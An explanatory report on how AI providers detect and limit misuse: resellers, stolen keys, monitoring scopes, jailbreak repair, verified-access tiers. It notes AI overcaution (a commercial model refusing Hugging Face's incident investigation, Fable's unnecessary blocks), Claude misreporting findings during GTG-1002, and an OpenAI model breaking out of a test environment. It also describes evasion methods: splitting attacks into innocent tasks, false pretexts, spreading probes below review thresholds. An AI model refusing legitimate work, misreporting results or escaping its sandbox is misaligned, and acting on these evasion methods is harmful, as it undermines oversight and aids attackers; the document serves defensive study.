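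Many customers of unofficial resellers are honest. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 of these resellers, which they call shadow APIs, in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time Zhang and Jiang's team finished writing.

When a provider bans a reseller's account, the reseller has to replace it, and the buyer may not notice. The provider also can't easily ban one attacker without cutting off the reseller's other customers.

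However, an attacker who uses a reseller may not get the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model connections from three services, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API but about 37% through the resellers. Some connections gave less harmful answers than the official model, while others scored nearly twice as high as it did for harmfulness. An attacker might therefore find a jailbreak that works on the substitute but fails on the real model, or get wrong answers because the substitute is weaker.

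### Stolen API keys

An API key is a secret code that a customer's software uses to identify itself. An attacker with a stolen key doesn't need to open an account or pass an identity check, because the real customer has already done so. The customer may also be billed for the attacker's use. If the provider bans the account, the customer loses the service and the attacker moves on to another key.

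Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, members collected customers' login details exposed in public sources and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. Some members built the software, others sold access at different prices, and buyers used it to make non-consensual sexual images of celebrities.

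Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used stolen API keys and made thousands of harmful images through Azure OpenAI. It also alleges that some of them had software for accessing several other companies' AI services. These allegations are not court findings.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court. A court order let the company seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases.

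Legal action can harm an attacker much more than a ban, because they may lose their anonymity and face prosecution. It is also slower, and courts may struggle to enforce a judgment against people in other countries. Microsoft says its case disrupted the group and created a strong deterrent. It published messages in which people blamed one another, which suggests that the case worried some members, but it gives no figures on whether key theft declined afterwards.

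### The burden on honest users

Honest customers also face a small risk of a ban with every request. Suppose the provider wrongly bans an account after one in every 100,000 harmless requests. A business that sends 10,000 requests a year would have about a 10% chance of losing its account that year, by the first formula in the simple model. The attacker may be able to replace an account for a few dollars, while the business has to interrupt its work and appeal.

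This is a reason not to ban people after a single suspicious request. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, repeated suspicious requests first lead to a temporary suspension. If they continue, the user gets a warning and then a ban, and a person reviews the worst cases before reporting anyone to the authorities. These steps protect honest users from mistakes, but they give an attacker more attempts with each account.

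Strict rate limits have a similar drawback. A limit of 10 requests a day would make a chatbot useless for many jobs, while an attacker with ten accounts could still send 100 a day.

Anthropic's identity check excludes anyone without an accepted physical document, and others may fail it because of a blurry photo or an expired passport. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers help to people who still can't verify themselves. The company Persona collects and holds the ID images, but Anthropic can view the records when needed, such as during an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data, but TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worried their data would be stored and used for other purposes.

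Strict checks may also push honest users towards the same resellers that attackers use. Zhang and colleagues attribute the growth of shadow APIs to high prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions. If more people turn to resellers, an attacker's requests become harder to distinguish from other users' requests. Requiring ID only for certain capabilities, as Anthropic does in some cases, spares most users the check but leaves ordinary accounts cheap to replace.

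## What does monitoring of users catch, and what does it miss?

Monitoring works best against people who send many suspicious requests from accounts that the provider can link to one another. It often misses harmful projects made up of ordinary-looking requests, and it can't cover what attackers do with other companies' models or on their own computers. AI companies publish reports on the misuse they catch, but these reports don't show how much the companies miss.

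### Four scopes of monitoring

A provider can check a single request and its answer, a whole conversation, an account's activity over time, or a group of linked accounts. Checking more activity makes it easier to see what someone is trying to do, but it usually takes longer and requires more data about users.

| Scope | Misuse it can reveal | How soon the provider can act | Cost in computing and staff | Likely false alarms | Privacy cost |
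|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exchange | An openly harmful request or answer | Before the user gets the answer | A check on every request, though each can be cheap | Harmless questions about dangerous subjects | Low, since the provider needn't keep the text |
| Conversation | A harmful request built up over several messages | During the conversation | Rises with the length of the conversation | Long technical discussions | The provider has to hold the text while the conversation lasts |
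| Account over time | Repeated probing; a project divided among many sessions | Hours to weeks | Low for counting earlier flags, high for rereading everything | Specialists who often trigger flags | Stored records of a person's work, which staff may read |
| Linked accounts | Replacement accounts, resellers and organised campaigns | Days to months | Mostly investigators' time | People who share a network or reseller with an attacker | Payment, network and identity data about many people |

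Checks on single exchanges work well against openly harmful requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an Iranian group that used free Claude accounts to build spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the group divided the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions.

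Even a full conversation can look innocent when it is part of a fraud. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play. The fraud was apparent only to someone who knew how many profiles the studio ran and that it advertised them as real people.

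Account-level monitoring works less well when several people share an account. Anthropic found a reseller's account through which a dozen or more customers sent tens of thousands of messages within days. One customer used Claude to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The account's overall pattern of use would have revealed little about that customer.

Investigators can link accounts through details such as shared payment cards or internet addresses. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind such a network instead of banning accounts individually. This gives the network's users more time to keep using their accounts, but it avoids warning them through individual bans.

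A link between accounts doesn't prove that they all took part in the misuse. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russia-based team designing attack drones, and found only ordinary freelance work in eight of them.

### Why probing is easier to notice than misuse

An attacker looking for a weakness fails often, and each blocked request leaves a record. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of harmless requests, which is the share of all live traffic that Anthropic's latest published classifier system flagged in its 2025 trial. An honest customer who sends 1,000 requests a month would get half a flag on average. Their chance of getting at least one would be:

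1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 39%

A provider that reviewed every account with a single flag would therefore review a large share of its busiest customers. But an attacker who sent 1,000 requests and had 90% of them blocked would collect 900 flags. The provider could wait for ten flags before reviewing an account and still catch this attacker early. If flags on harmless requests were independent, fewer than one honest customer in a billion would reach ten flags in a month.

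In practice, false alarms aren't independent. A toxicologist or security researcher may trigger the classifier every day for legitimate reasons, so most false alarms would fall on a small group of specialists. A reviewer would have to look at what these specialists were asking, and perhaps at who employs them.

Someone with a finished jailbreak is much harder to spot than someone still developing one. If the classifier flags only 2% of their requests, they can collect 60 harmful answers while triggering about one flag, which is within the normal range for an honest customer. The provider then has to recognise the misuse from the content or timing of the requests.

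In one case of probing that Anthropic describes, an AI company trying to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract it. Most of them failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The failed requests could have warned Anthropic, but its report doesn't say whether staff noticed the test before the campaign began.

Attackers can hide most of their failed attempts from the provider by practising on an open-weight model or a stolen classifier. In the earlier copied-classifier example, the provider would see one or two failures on average instead of 24. Practising on an open-weight model helps less against the best-protected systems, so attackers who rely on it may still have to do some probing that the provider can see.

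An attacker can also spread the attempts over many accounts. If the attacker with 900 flags used 100 accounts, each would have nine, just below the threshold for review. The provider would have to link the accounts to notice anything unusual.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run software, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the attack and the company's response.

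The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. At one technology company, the attackers used Claude to search databases, extract data and sort it by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

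Checks on individual requests didn't stop the campaign because the attackers' software had divided it into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. The attackers also claimed to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. A provider can't easily check such claims from the text alone, since real security testers make similar requests.

Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, with several operations per second. It also sent Claude far more data than it received back as text, which suggested that the model was analysing stolen files. Anthropic cites these patterns as evidence of automation but doesn't specify which signal led to detection. A provider can measure request rates and data volumes without reading conversations, but many honest businesses also run automated jobs with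 large files.

Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, which may be quick for an investigation of this size. It banned accounts as it found them, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The attackers worked much faster. In the report's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database.

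Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it went unnoticed. The bans couldn't undo the break-ins. Anthropic found evidence that the attackers had passed their access to other teams, who could keep spying on the victims without Claude.

Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Defenders can't count on future models making as many mistakes.

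This account comes from Anthropic alone, and the report doesn't name the victims. It is good evidence that monitoring over time can catch an attack that checks on single requests miss, and also evidence that a skilled group can do serious damage before it is caught.

### What the 2026 reports add

Anthropic's September report describes in more detail how far some attackers got. Its cases span December 2025 to August 2026. The company chose them because they were notable or new, so they aren't a sample of ordinary misuse.

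| Case | Reported activity | What first exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking political hacker | A month of attacks using stolen API keys; access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Not stated |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | About three weeks of attacks using one stolen key | Not stated |
| Rocket developers in Yemen | Guidance software and an apparently failed test launch | An internal investigation |
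| Pro-Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Daily radio broadcasts | A tip from an outside research group |
| Platform giving virus researchers covert access to Claude | Service to dozens of researchers | A blocked request for help with a grant application |

In the virus research case, a narrow check led to a wider investigation. Anthropic's classifier had already blocked the exchanges about the grant, which proposed making a virus more transmissible. Investigators looked further because the work was planned for a military institute, and they found the whole platform behind the request. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. The platform's operator regained access within days of the bans.

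Intent was unclear in much of the other biology work too. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversarial countries, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. An automated system can find such projects, but an expert has to decide which ones are dangerous.

One of the hackers with stolen keys hid by mixing his requests with those of the keys' real owners, so part of each account's history came from an honest customer. Monitoring could still detect a sudden change in subject or volume.

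Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers using software that pools accounts from several AI companies, which can hide one person's pattern of use among everyone else's. They also use tools that open new accounts automatically. Google recommends that providers look for the network infrastructure behind these pooling services, which may stay recognisable even when the accounts change.

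Some attackers make little effort to hide. Google saw the hacking group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways to exploit them. A system that monitors whole accounts has a good chance of detecting that much repetition, even if no single prompt looks harmful.

### How a provider repairs a weakness

Once a provider learns of a jailbreak, its staff first reproduce it and work out why the safeguards failed. An attacker could get around a block on the exact wording by changing a few words, so the staff then write or generate many variations on the technique, covering different subjects and phrasings, and train a classifier to recognise them.

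The training data also needs harmless requests that look similar. Without them, the classifier may learn to block anything with the same format or vocabulary. The staff then test it on variations kept out of training and on ordinary traffic. If it misses too many attacks or blocks too many honest users, they adjust it and test again. They may also run it on live traffic for a while without blocking anything, as Anthropic did in the 2025 trial.

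Once a developer releases a new classifier, attackers look for ways around it and the cycle starts again. Developers use the misuse they find through monitoring to improve the next version. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers and expanded its probes to cover high-risk behaviour it found. It also improved its cyber classifiers after GTG-1002.

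The time a jailbreak remains useful has two parts:

useful life = time until the provider learns of it + time to repair it

Published repair times vary with the type of flaw. OpenAI fixed two conventional software faults in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, while Anthropic announced its new classifier for Fable 5 eighteen days after the export controls. Neither figure includes any time when attackers might have known about the weakness before the company did.

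The time before a provider discovers a jailbreak can matter more than the time it takes to fix it. If attackers used a jailbreak quietly for 60 days and the fix took 18, the jailbreak would have worked for 78 days. Cutting the fix to one day would still leave 61 days, while discovering the jailbreak on the first day could have cut the total to about 19, even with the slower fix.

Bounty programmes are meant to shorten the first part by paying outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic's paid classifier tests did this before the company deployed its newest designs. In June 2026, Anthropic also announced a programme on HackerOne, a site that handles such reports for many companies, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5. A new team was to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already being used to attack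 power grids, Anthropic promised to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity.

Bounties also let honest researchers tell a provider that they are testing its safeguards. Their testing produces the same pattern of blocked requests as an attack, so a provider that knows who is taking part can avoid banning them by mistake.

However, a reward doesn't guarantee that the finder will stop using a weakness. One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 for ordinary software flaws from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Someone could likewise report one jailbreak for money and keep a better one secret.

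### Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, which means the provider doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. A hospital or law firm may need this to protect patients or clients. Classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but investigators can't go back and look for misuse spread across exchanges that each looked harmless.

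The platform for virus researchers used a zero-retention service to hide its content. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology capabilities requires some data retention and checks on who the users are.

A provider could compromise by keeping only flagged exchanges, or by recording classifier scores and request times without the text. Scores would preserve evidence of probing, and request times might reveal automated activity like GTG-1002's. Neither approach would help much against an attacker who carefully divides a project into requests that never trigger a flag individually.

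Keeping more user data for monitoring exposes more people's private information. While investigating distillation, Anthropic found that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. The requests contained internal documents, working passwords and surveillance footage of a particular person. The customers thought they were using a different company's model and were probably unaware that Anthropic could read their data. Investigators may need such records to identify a campaign, but the people whose information is in them haven't agreed to have it searched.

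### Activity divided among companies

A developer may also have incomplete information about customers who use its model through another company. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Depending on their contracts, the cloud company may hold the customer's identity and payment details while the developer sees only some of the activity, or none of the text. An attacker who uses two of these services might look like two unrelated customers unless the companies compare records.

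Dividing a task among different AI companies creates a similar gap. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. The dating-app studio used Claude for its fake profiles, a second model to suggest replies for paid workers and a third to create images. The platform for virus researchers automatically sent a competitor's more permissive model the questions that Claude would refuse.

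Brown and colleagues tested monitoring with a memory of earlier requests, which can connect the parts of a task within one service but not across several. Companies can warn one another, as Anthropic did in both of these cases, but such warnings usually follow an investigation, and the attackers may have finished by then. Routinely sharing user records might reveal more attacks, but it would intrude much more on users' privacy.

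Providers cannot monitor the part of a project that runs on the attacker's own machines. A China-based researcher building targeting software for air-defence suppression used a privately hosted model alongside Claude. The rocket developers in Yemen had built simulation tools that would still work without Claude after the bans.

### Counting the attackers nobody caught

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, but that number doesn't measure how well its monitoring works. If the monitoring caught 80% of such accounts, there were about 1,040 in total and it missed 208. If it caught 10%, there were 8,320 and it missed almost 7,500. A rise in bans could mean better monitoring, more attackers or stricter rules.

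Providers could estimate what they miss by having testers carry out realistic harmful projects without telling the monitoring team. They could also use outside reports. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public sources among the places its investigators get leads. If outsiders report 20 attackers and the provider's own systems had already flagged 15 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of about 75%. The estimate could be too high, because attackers careless enough for outsiders to notice may also be easier for the provider to catch.

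Some misuse is discovered only from the damage it causes or the tools attackers leave behind. A May 2026 report from Google Threat Intelligence Group describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw. Based on the style of their code, Google has high confidence that an AI model helped them find and exploit the flaw, but doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini. The criminals may have used another company's closed model without anyone noticing, or an open-weight model that nobody was monitoring.

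## Do verified-access tiers keep powerful models away from attackers?

Verified-access tiers make the least restricted models harder for attackers to reach, but companies haven't published data showing how often attackers get in anyway. In April 2026, a small group used one of Anthropic's restricted models for two weeks before journalists exposed it.

Companies with verified-access tiers give the public a model with strict safeguards and place fewer restrictions on vetted customers. Vetting is meant to keep attackers out from the start, while monitoring can only respond to what users do.

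### From structured access to verified tiers

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers let people use an AI system without giving them copies of it. The developer has to limit what people can do with the system and stop them from removing those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane thought this would work best through cloud services, where the developer keeps control of the software. The 2026 programmes apply the same idea but set different limits for different users.

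In February 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, alongside what was then its strongest cybersecurity model. On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave some 40 technology firms and other institutions exclusive access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work, according to Tech Brew (2026). A week later, OpenAI said it was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, TechInformed reported.

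Mythos Preview had no public version. In June, Anthropic released one model as Fable 5 for everyone and as Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners, so the public could use the model for ordinary work without its most dangerous cyber abilities. After the June suspension, Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations, then Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The two companies' programmes have since become more alike. In August, OpenAI divided its programme, now called Daybreak, into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for more advanced security testing. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

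### The programmes at the end of 2026

The table shows the main programmes as of the end of November 2026. The details of Anthropic's cyber tiers come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, and the details of Daybreak come from OpenAI's help pages. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) is the source for the biology programme, but it doesn't describe the programme's entry checks or monitoring.

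| Tier | Who may enter | What the company checks | Which safeguards it relaxes | What it monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Identity; a paid subscription | Blocks on malware analysis, incident investigation and checking vulnerabilities | Stored requests and answers, for signs of cyber misuse |
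| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only | The business itself; phishing-resistant sign-in; control of credentials | Also blocks on authorised simulated attacks, but not on ransomware or high-risk systems | As for Defense |
| Anthropic, Specialized | A few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids; existing Glasswing members | Each applicant, together with the US government | Nearly all cyber blocks | As for Defense |
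| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Identity, intended use and risk; for individuals, also a paid plan and a physical security key | Some refusals on older and less capable models | Most ordinary safeguards stay on |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Stronger verification than for Blue; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Some refusals on the strongest general models; access to specialised cyber models | For GPT-6 Cyber, also actions outside the customer's authorisation |
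| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Organisations that apply | No details reported | Fable's stricter biology safeguards, through access to Mythos | No details reported |

OpenAI requires a higher tier for its more powerful models. It normally keeps GPT-6 Astra's standard safeguards in place for Blue users, unless they work in an organisation that it has also approved for Red. With the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI relaxes refusals only for requests made under Red. The customer also has to switch Daybreak on for the request, so someone who steals an ordinary employee's account at an approved company may get only the standard version.

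Anthropic has published results from running Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each, under each access tier's safeguards. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34 of the 50 attempts.

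That last figure is 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives a success rate of 67.6% without any safeguards, so the classifiers hardly restrict a Red Team member for operations like these. Anthropic has to rely on its choice of members and its monitoring instead. A dishonest Defense member would get much less help by asking directly. The test counted how often the safeguards interrupted set tasks, which doesn't show how well they would resist a member trying to bypass them.

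### What tiers can achieve

Restricting access to a model keeps outsiders from probing it, and this protection is strongest when the model differs from anything the public can use. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber specifically for security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the model does better than Astra on most cyber tasks, even those that Astra doesn't refuse. Someone who jailbroke Astra would still lack some of GPT-6 Cyber's abilities.

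Vetting Mythos users gives weaker protection because Mythos and Fable share an underlying model. An attacker who found a universal jailbreak for Fable's cyber safeguards could get much of what Mythos offers without being vetted.

Tiers also let a company make the public version stricter, because specialists have another way to get help. Suppose 1,000 people want help writing software exploits and 990 of them are honest. If the company refuses them all, it turns away 990 honest people to stop ten attackers. If 900 of the honest people join a verified tier, refusing everyone else turns away only 90 honest people.

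Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and most biology research. In early testing, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary, and better classifiers can spare honest users some of these blocks without moving them to a verified tier.

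Restricted access can also give defenders a head start. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. They have rated more than 33,000 of these as critical or high severity. But Punto Informatico reports that just over 9,300 patches have been released so far. One patch can fix several flaws, and the figures come from only 33 organisations, so the size of the backlog is uncertain. The head start protects people only once someone has fixed the flaws and users have installed the fixes.

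### Ways into a restricted tier

Each new member gives attackers another organisation to target. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 1% chance of letting an attacker in during a year. Using the same formula as for repeated jailbreak attempts, a programme with 40 members would have a 33% chance of at least one break-in a year. A programme with 1,000 members would almost certainly have at least one, and about ten on average.

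The harm also depends on how long each attacker keeps access. If the company ends each of ten break-ins within a day, attackers get at most ten days of unauthorised use. The smaller programme's expected 0.4 break-ins a year would add up to the same ten days if each lasted 25 days. A large programme with good monitoring could therefore be as safe as a small one with poor monitoring, provided that attackers can't do serious damage in a day. A small programme may also be riskier than its number of members suggests if those members are very large companies, where many employees and contractors could misuse their access.

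Companies have added defences against stolen credentials. Since 1 October 2026, individuals using Daybreak have needed a physical security key, a small device that proves their identity when they sign in, so a stolen password alone is not enough. An organisation using GPT-6 Cyber through the API has to connect from approved internet addresses, so an attacker who stole its API key would also have to send requests through one of those addresses.

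A careless partner could still pass access on, perhaps by building the model into a product that anyone can buy. OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak, use it in customer-facing services or let outsiders use it. A separate partner programme is for companies that want to build services for customers. Anthropic lets Claude Enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code and tracks fixes, even if they haven't joined the Cyber Verification Program. Attackers could also use a list of unfixed flaws, so the safety of this route depends on how well the product limits which code customers can scan and what they can do with the results.

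Dishonest insiders are harder to stop because they already have the right key, computer and internet address. Their work may also look like authorised security testing, as GTG-1002's did. The only difference may be that authorised testers have a contract, which the AI company never sees.

OpenAI says it monitors GPT-6 Cyber for actions outside the customer's authorisation. In one evaluation, the model avoided attacking an out-of-scope service in 99.93% of tests, and in 100% when given additional safety instructions. This is good evidence that the model usually stays within the limits it is given, but a dishonest customer could give it false limits by describing a victim's network as their own.

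Monitoring such customers requires records. Anthropic's cyber programme generally requires data retention, but organisations approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 with zero data retention could temporarily join without it. Anthropic planned to replace this exception with a system that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls. OpenAI doesn't automatically exempt Daybreak members from data retention, and customers who use GPT-6 Cyber under a zero-retention agreement also need a system called Private Safety Processing.

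### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Members of a private Discord group that looked for information about unreleased AI models gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg first reported this two weeks later, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The Next Web reported that the group proved its access with screenshots and a live demonstration.

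One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic and already had credentials, so the group didn't need to get a false Glasswing application approved. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group combined those credentials with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up. The leak helped them guess the model's online address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. This shows how inside information can add to an attacker's access, although here it helped the group find a model rather than defeat a classifier.

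The group used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and reportedly had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic later ended the access and said nobody had taken any weights. It found no sign in its initial investigation that the group had gone beyond the vendor's systems into Anthropic's.

ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the group avoided cybersecurity tasks to reduce the risk of detection. A classifier for detecting cyberattacks would have been unlikely to flag a request to build a website, whoever sent it. Checking the accounts that used the model against a list of authorised users might have worked better, because that check doesn't depend on the content of the requests.

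According to Fortune (2026), the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. The public accounts don't show whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg contacted it. The case shows that someone who never applied to a restricted tier can gain access on its first day. One case can't show how often this happens, and similar access by a criminal group might go unreported because the group would have no reason to demonstrate it to journalists.

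### Fewer outside testers

Anyone with an account can test the safeguards of a public model, as FAR.AI did with Fable 5. The developer of a restricted model decides who can test it. This keeps attackers from probing the model, but also keeps out independent researchers who might find problems the developer missed.

Even established testers can lose access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had left the UK AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. But by November, the Institute had tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, as had Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The episode shows that outside testing of a restricted model depends on the developer, which can change its decision with each release.

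### Defenders who can't get in

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed openly about this problem in April 2026. Anthropic argued that a slow, cautious release would help limit an arms race with hackers. Gold reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that OpenAI's Sasha Baker told CNN cyber defence shouldn't be reserved for "the Fortune 50" or the biggest companies that could afford it. OpenAI was then opening its programme to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices.

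OpenAI's argument is strong for small organisations such as hospitals and local governments, which run vulnerable systems but have few security staff. It is weaker as an argument for giving them every offensive tool, because a hospital may need help analysing malware far more often than help writing a new exploit. OpenAI and Anthropic now reflect this difference by making their defensive tiers easier to enter than their offensive ones. Individual researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense tier and for Daybreak Blue, but not for either company's Red tier.

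Governments can also decide who gets access to a model. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing the companies without a law, a set process or oversight.

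Defenders outside the United States have particular reason to worry. When the US export order took effect that month, the security company Dragos and the technology company Cisco kept their preview access to Mythos, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). In November, Anthropic extended Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud (Anthropic, 2026, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders*). That extension does not help public bodies in other countries.

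Defenders who stay on the public version face what Bianco (2026) calls a "safety penalty", the time an analyst loses when a model refuses legitimate work, such as decoding malware, while attackers choose models that don't refuse. Bianco works for Talos, the security research group at Cisco, which was an early Mythos partner, so this isn't just a complaint from a company that was shut out.

His main example comes from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked a commercial model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and the switch delayed its response. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models as its business, so few other organisations could have switched as easily.

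The case is good evidence that refusals can slow an emergency response, though Bianco doesn't say how long the delay was or how often this happens. Anthropic expanded its programme six weeks after he wrote, and its Defense tier covers this kind of investigation. But approval can take a few days, so a company that applies only after an attack has begun may get access too late. Bianco recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a second model ready.

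Despite better access to the defensive tiers, some researchers still complain that the remaining limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use unrestricted open-weight models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

### Measuring whether vetting works

Companies have published how many flaws the members of their verified-access programmes found and how often each tier blocks a request. Neither figure measures how well the companies vet applicants, because a programme's members could find thousands of flaws even if it had admitted several attackers.

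A company could test its entry checks by paying a red team to submit false applications, much as Clymer and colleagues propose testing the checks on replacement accounts. Sixty rejections in a row would suggest that fewer than about 5% of similar applications would succeed, by the statistical rule FAR.AI applied to its failed searches. False applications wouldn't test the route used to reach Mythos Preview, so a second team could try to get in through existing members by borrowing a contractor's account or using a stolen key.

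The company would also need to publish how many members it had caught misusing their access and how it found them. As with account bans, a low number could mean good vetting or poor detection. The time between the first unauthorised use and its discovery would be more informative, especially for cases that outsiders reported. The black-market price of restricted access would also help, because a high price would suggest that attackers find access hard to get.

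A company could make its vetting look better by rejecting nearly everyone, so it also matters how many honest applicants it rejects, how long approval takes and how often members still have legitimate work blocked. Data on small organisations and foreign applicants would show whether vetting that kept attackers out also kept out the defenders with the fewest alternatives.

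## Does protecting one model matter if attackers can use another?

Protecting a model matters to the extent that attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. Blocking a strong model from doing a task achieves little if a weaker, unguarded model can already do it, but if only the strongest model can, its safeguards may be the attacker's main obstacle.

A bypass can be judged in the same way:

gain from a bypass = harmful tasks it unlocks that the attacker couldn't do by other means

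Suppose there are 100 hacking tasks. A model that anyone can download completes 20 of them, and a stronger closed model without its safeguards completes 60, including the same 20. If a bypass of the closed model's safeguards unlocks only 15 tasks, all among those 20, attackers gain nothing they couldn't already do with the downloadable model. If it unlocks 30 tasks, ten of which the downloadable model can't complete, attackers gain those ten. A universal jailbreak that removed every safeguard would add 40.

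Protecting a model also matters when the alternative is noticeably more expensive or less reliable. If a weaker model finds a certain flaw once in 50 attempts and a stronger one finds it every time, bypassing the stronger model's safeguards still saves the attacker time.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government and Anthropic disagreed over such a bypass in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards over the previous month. Those safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

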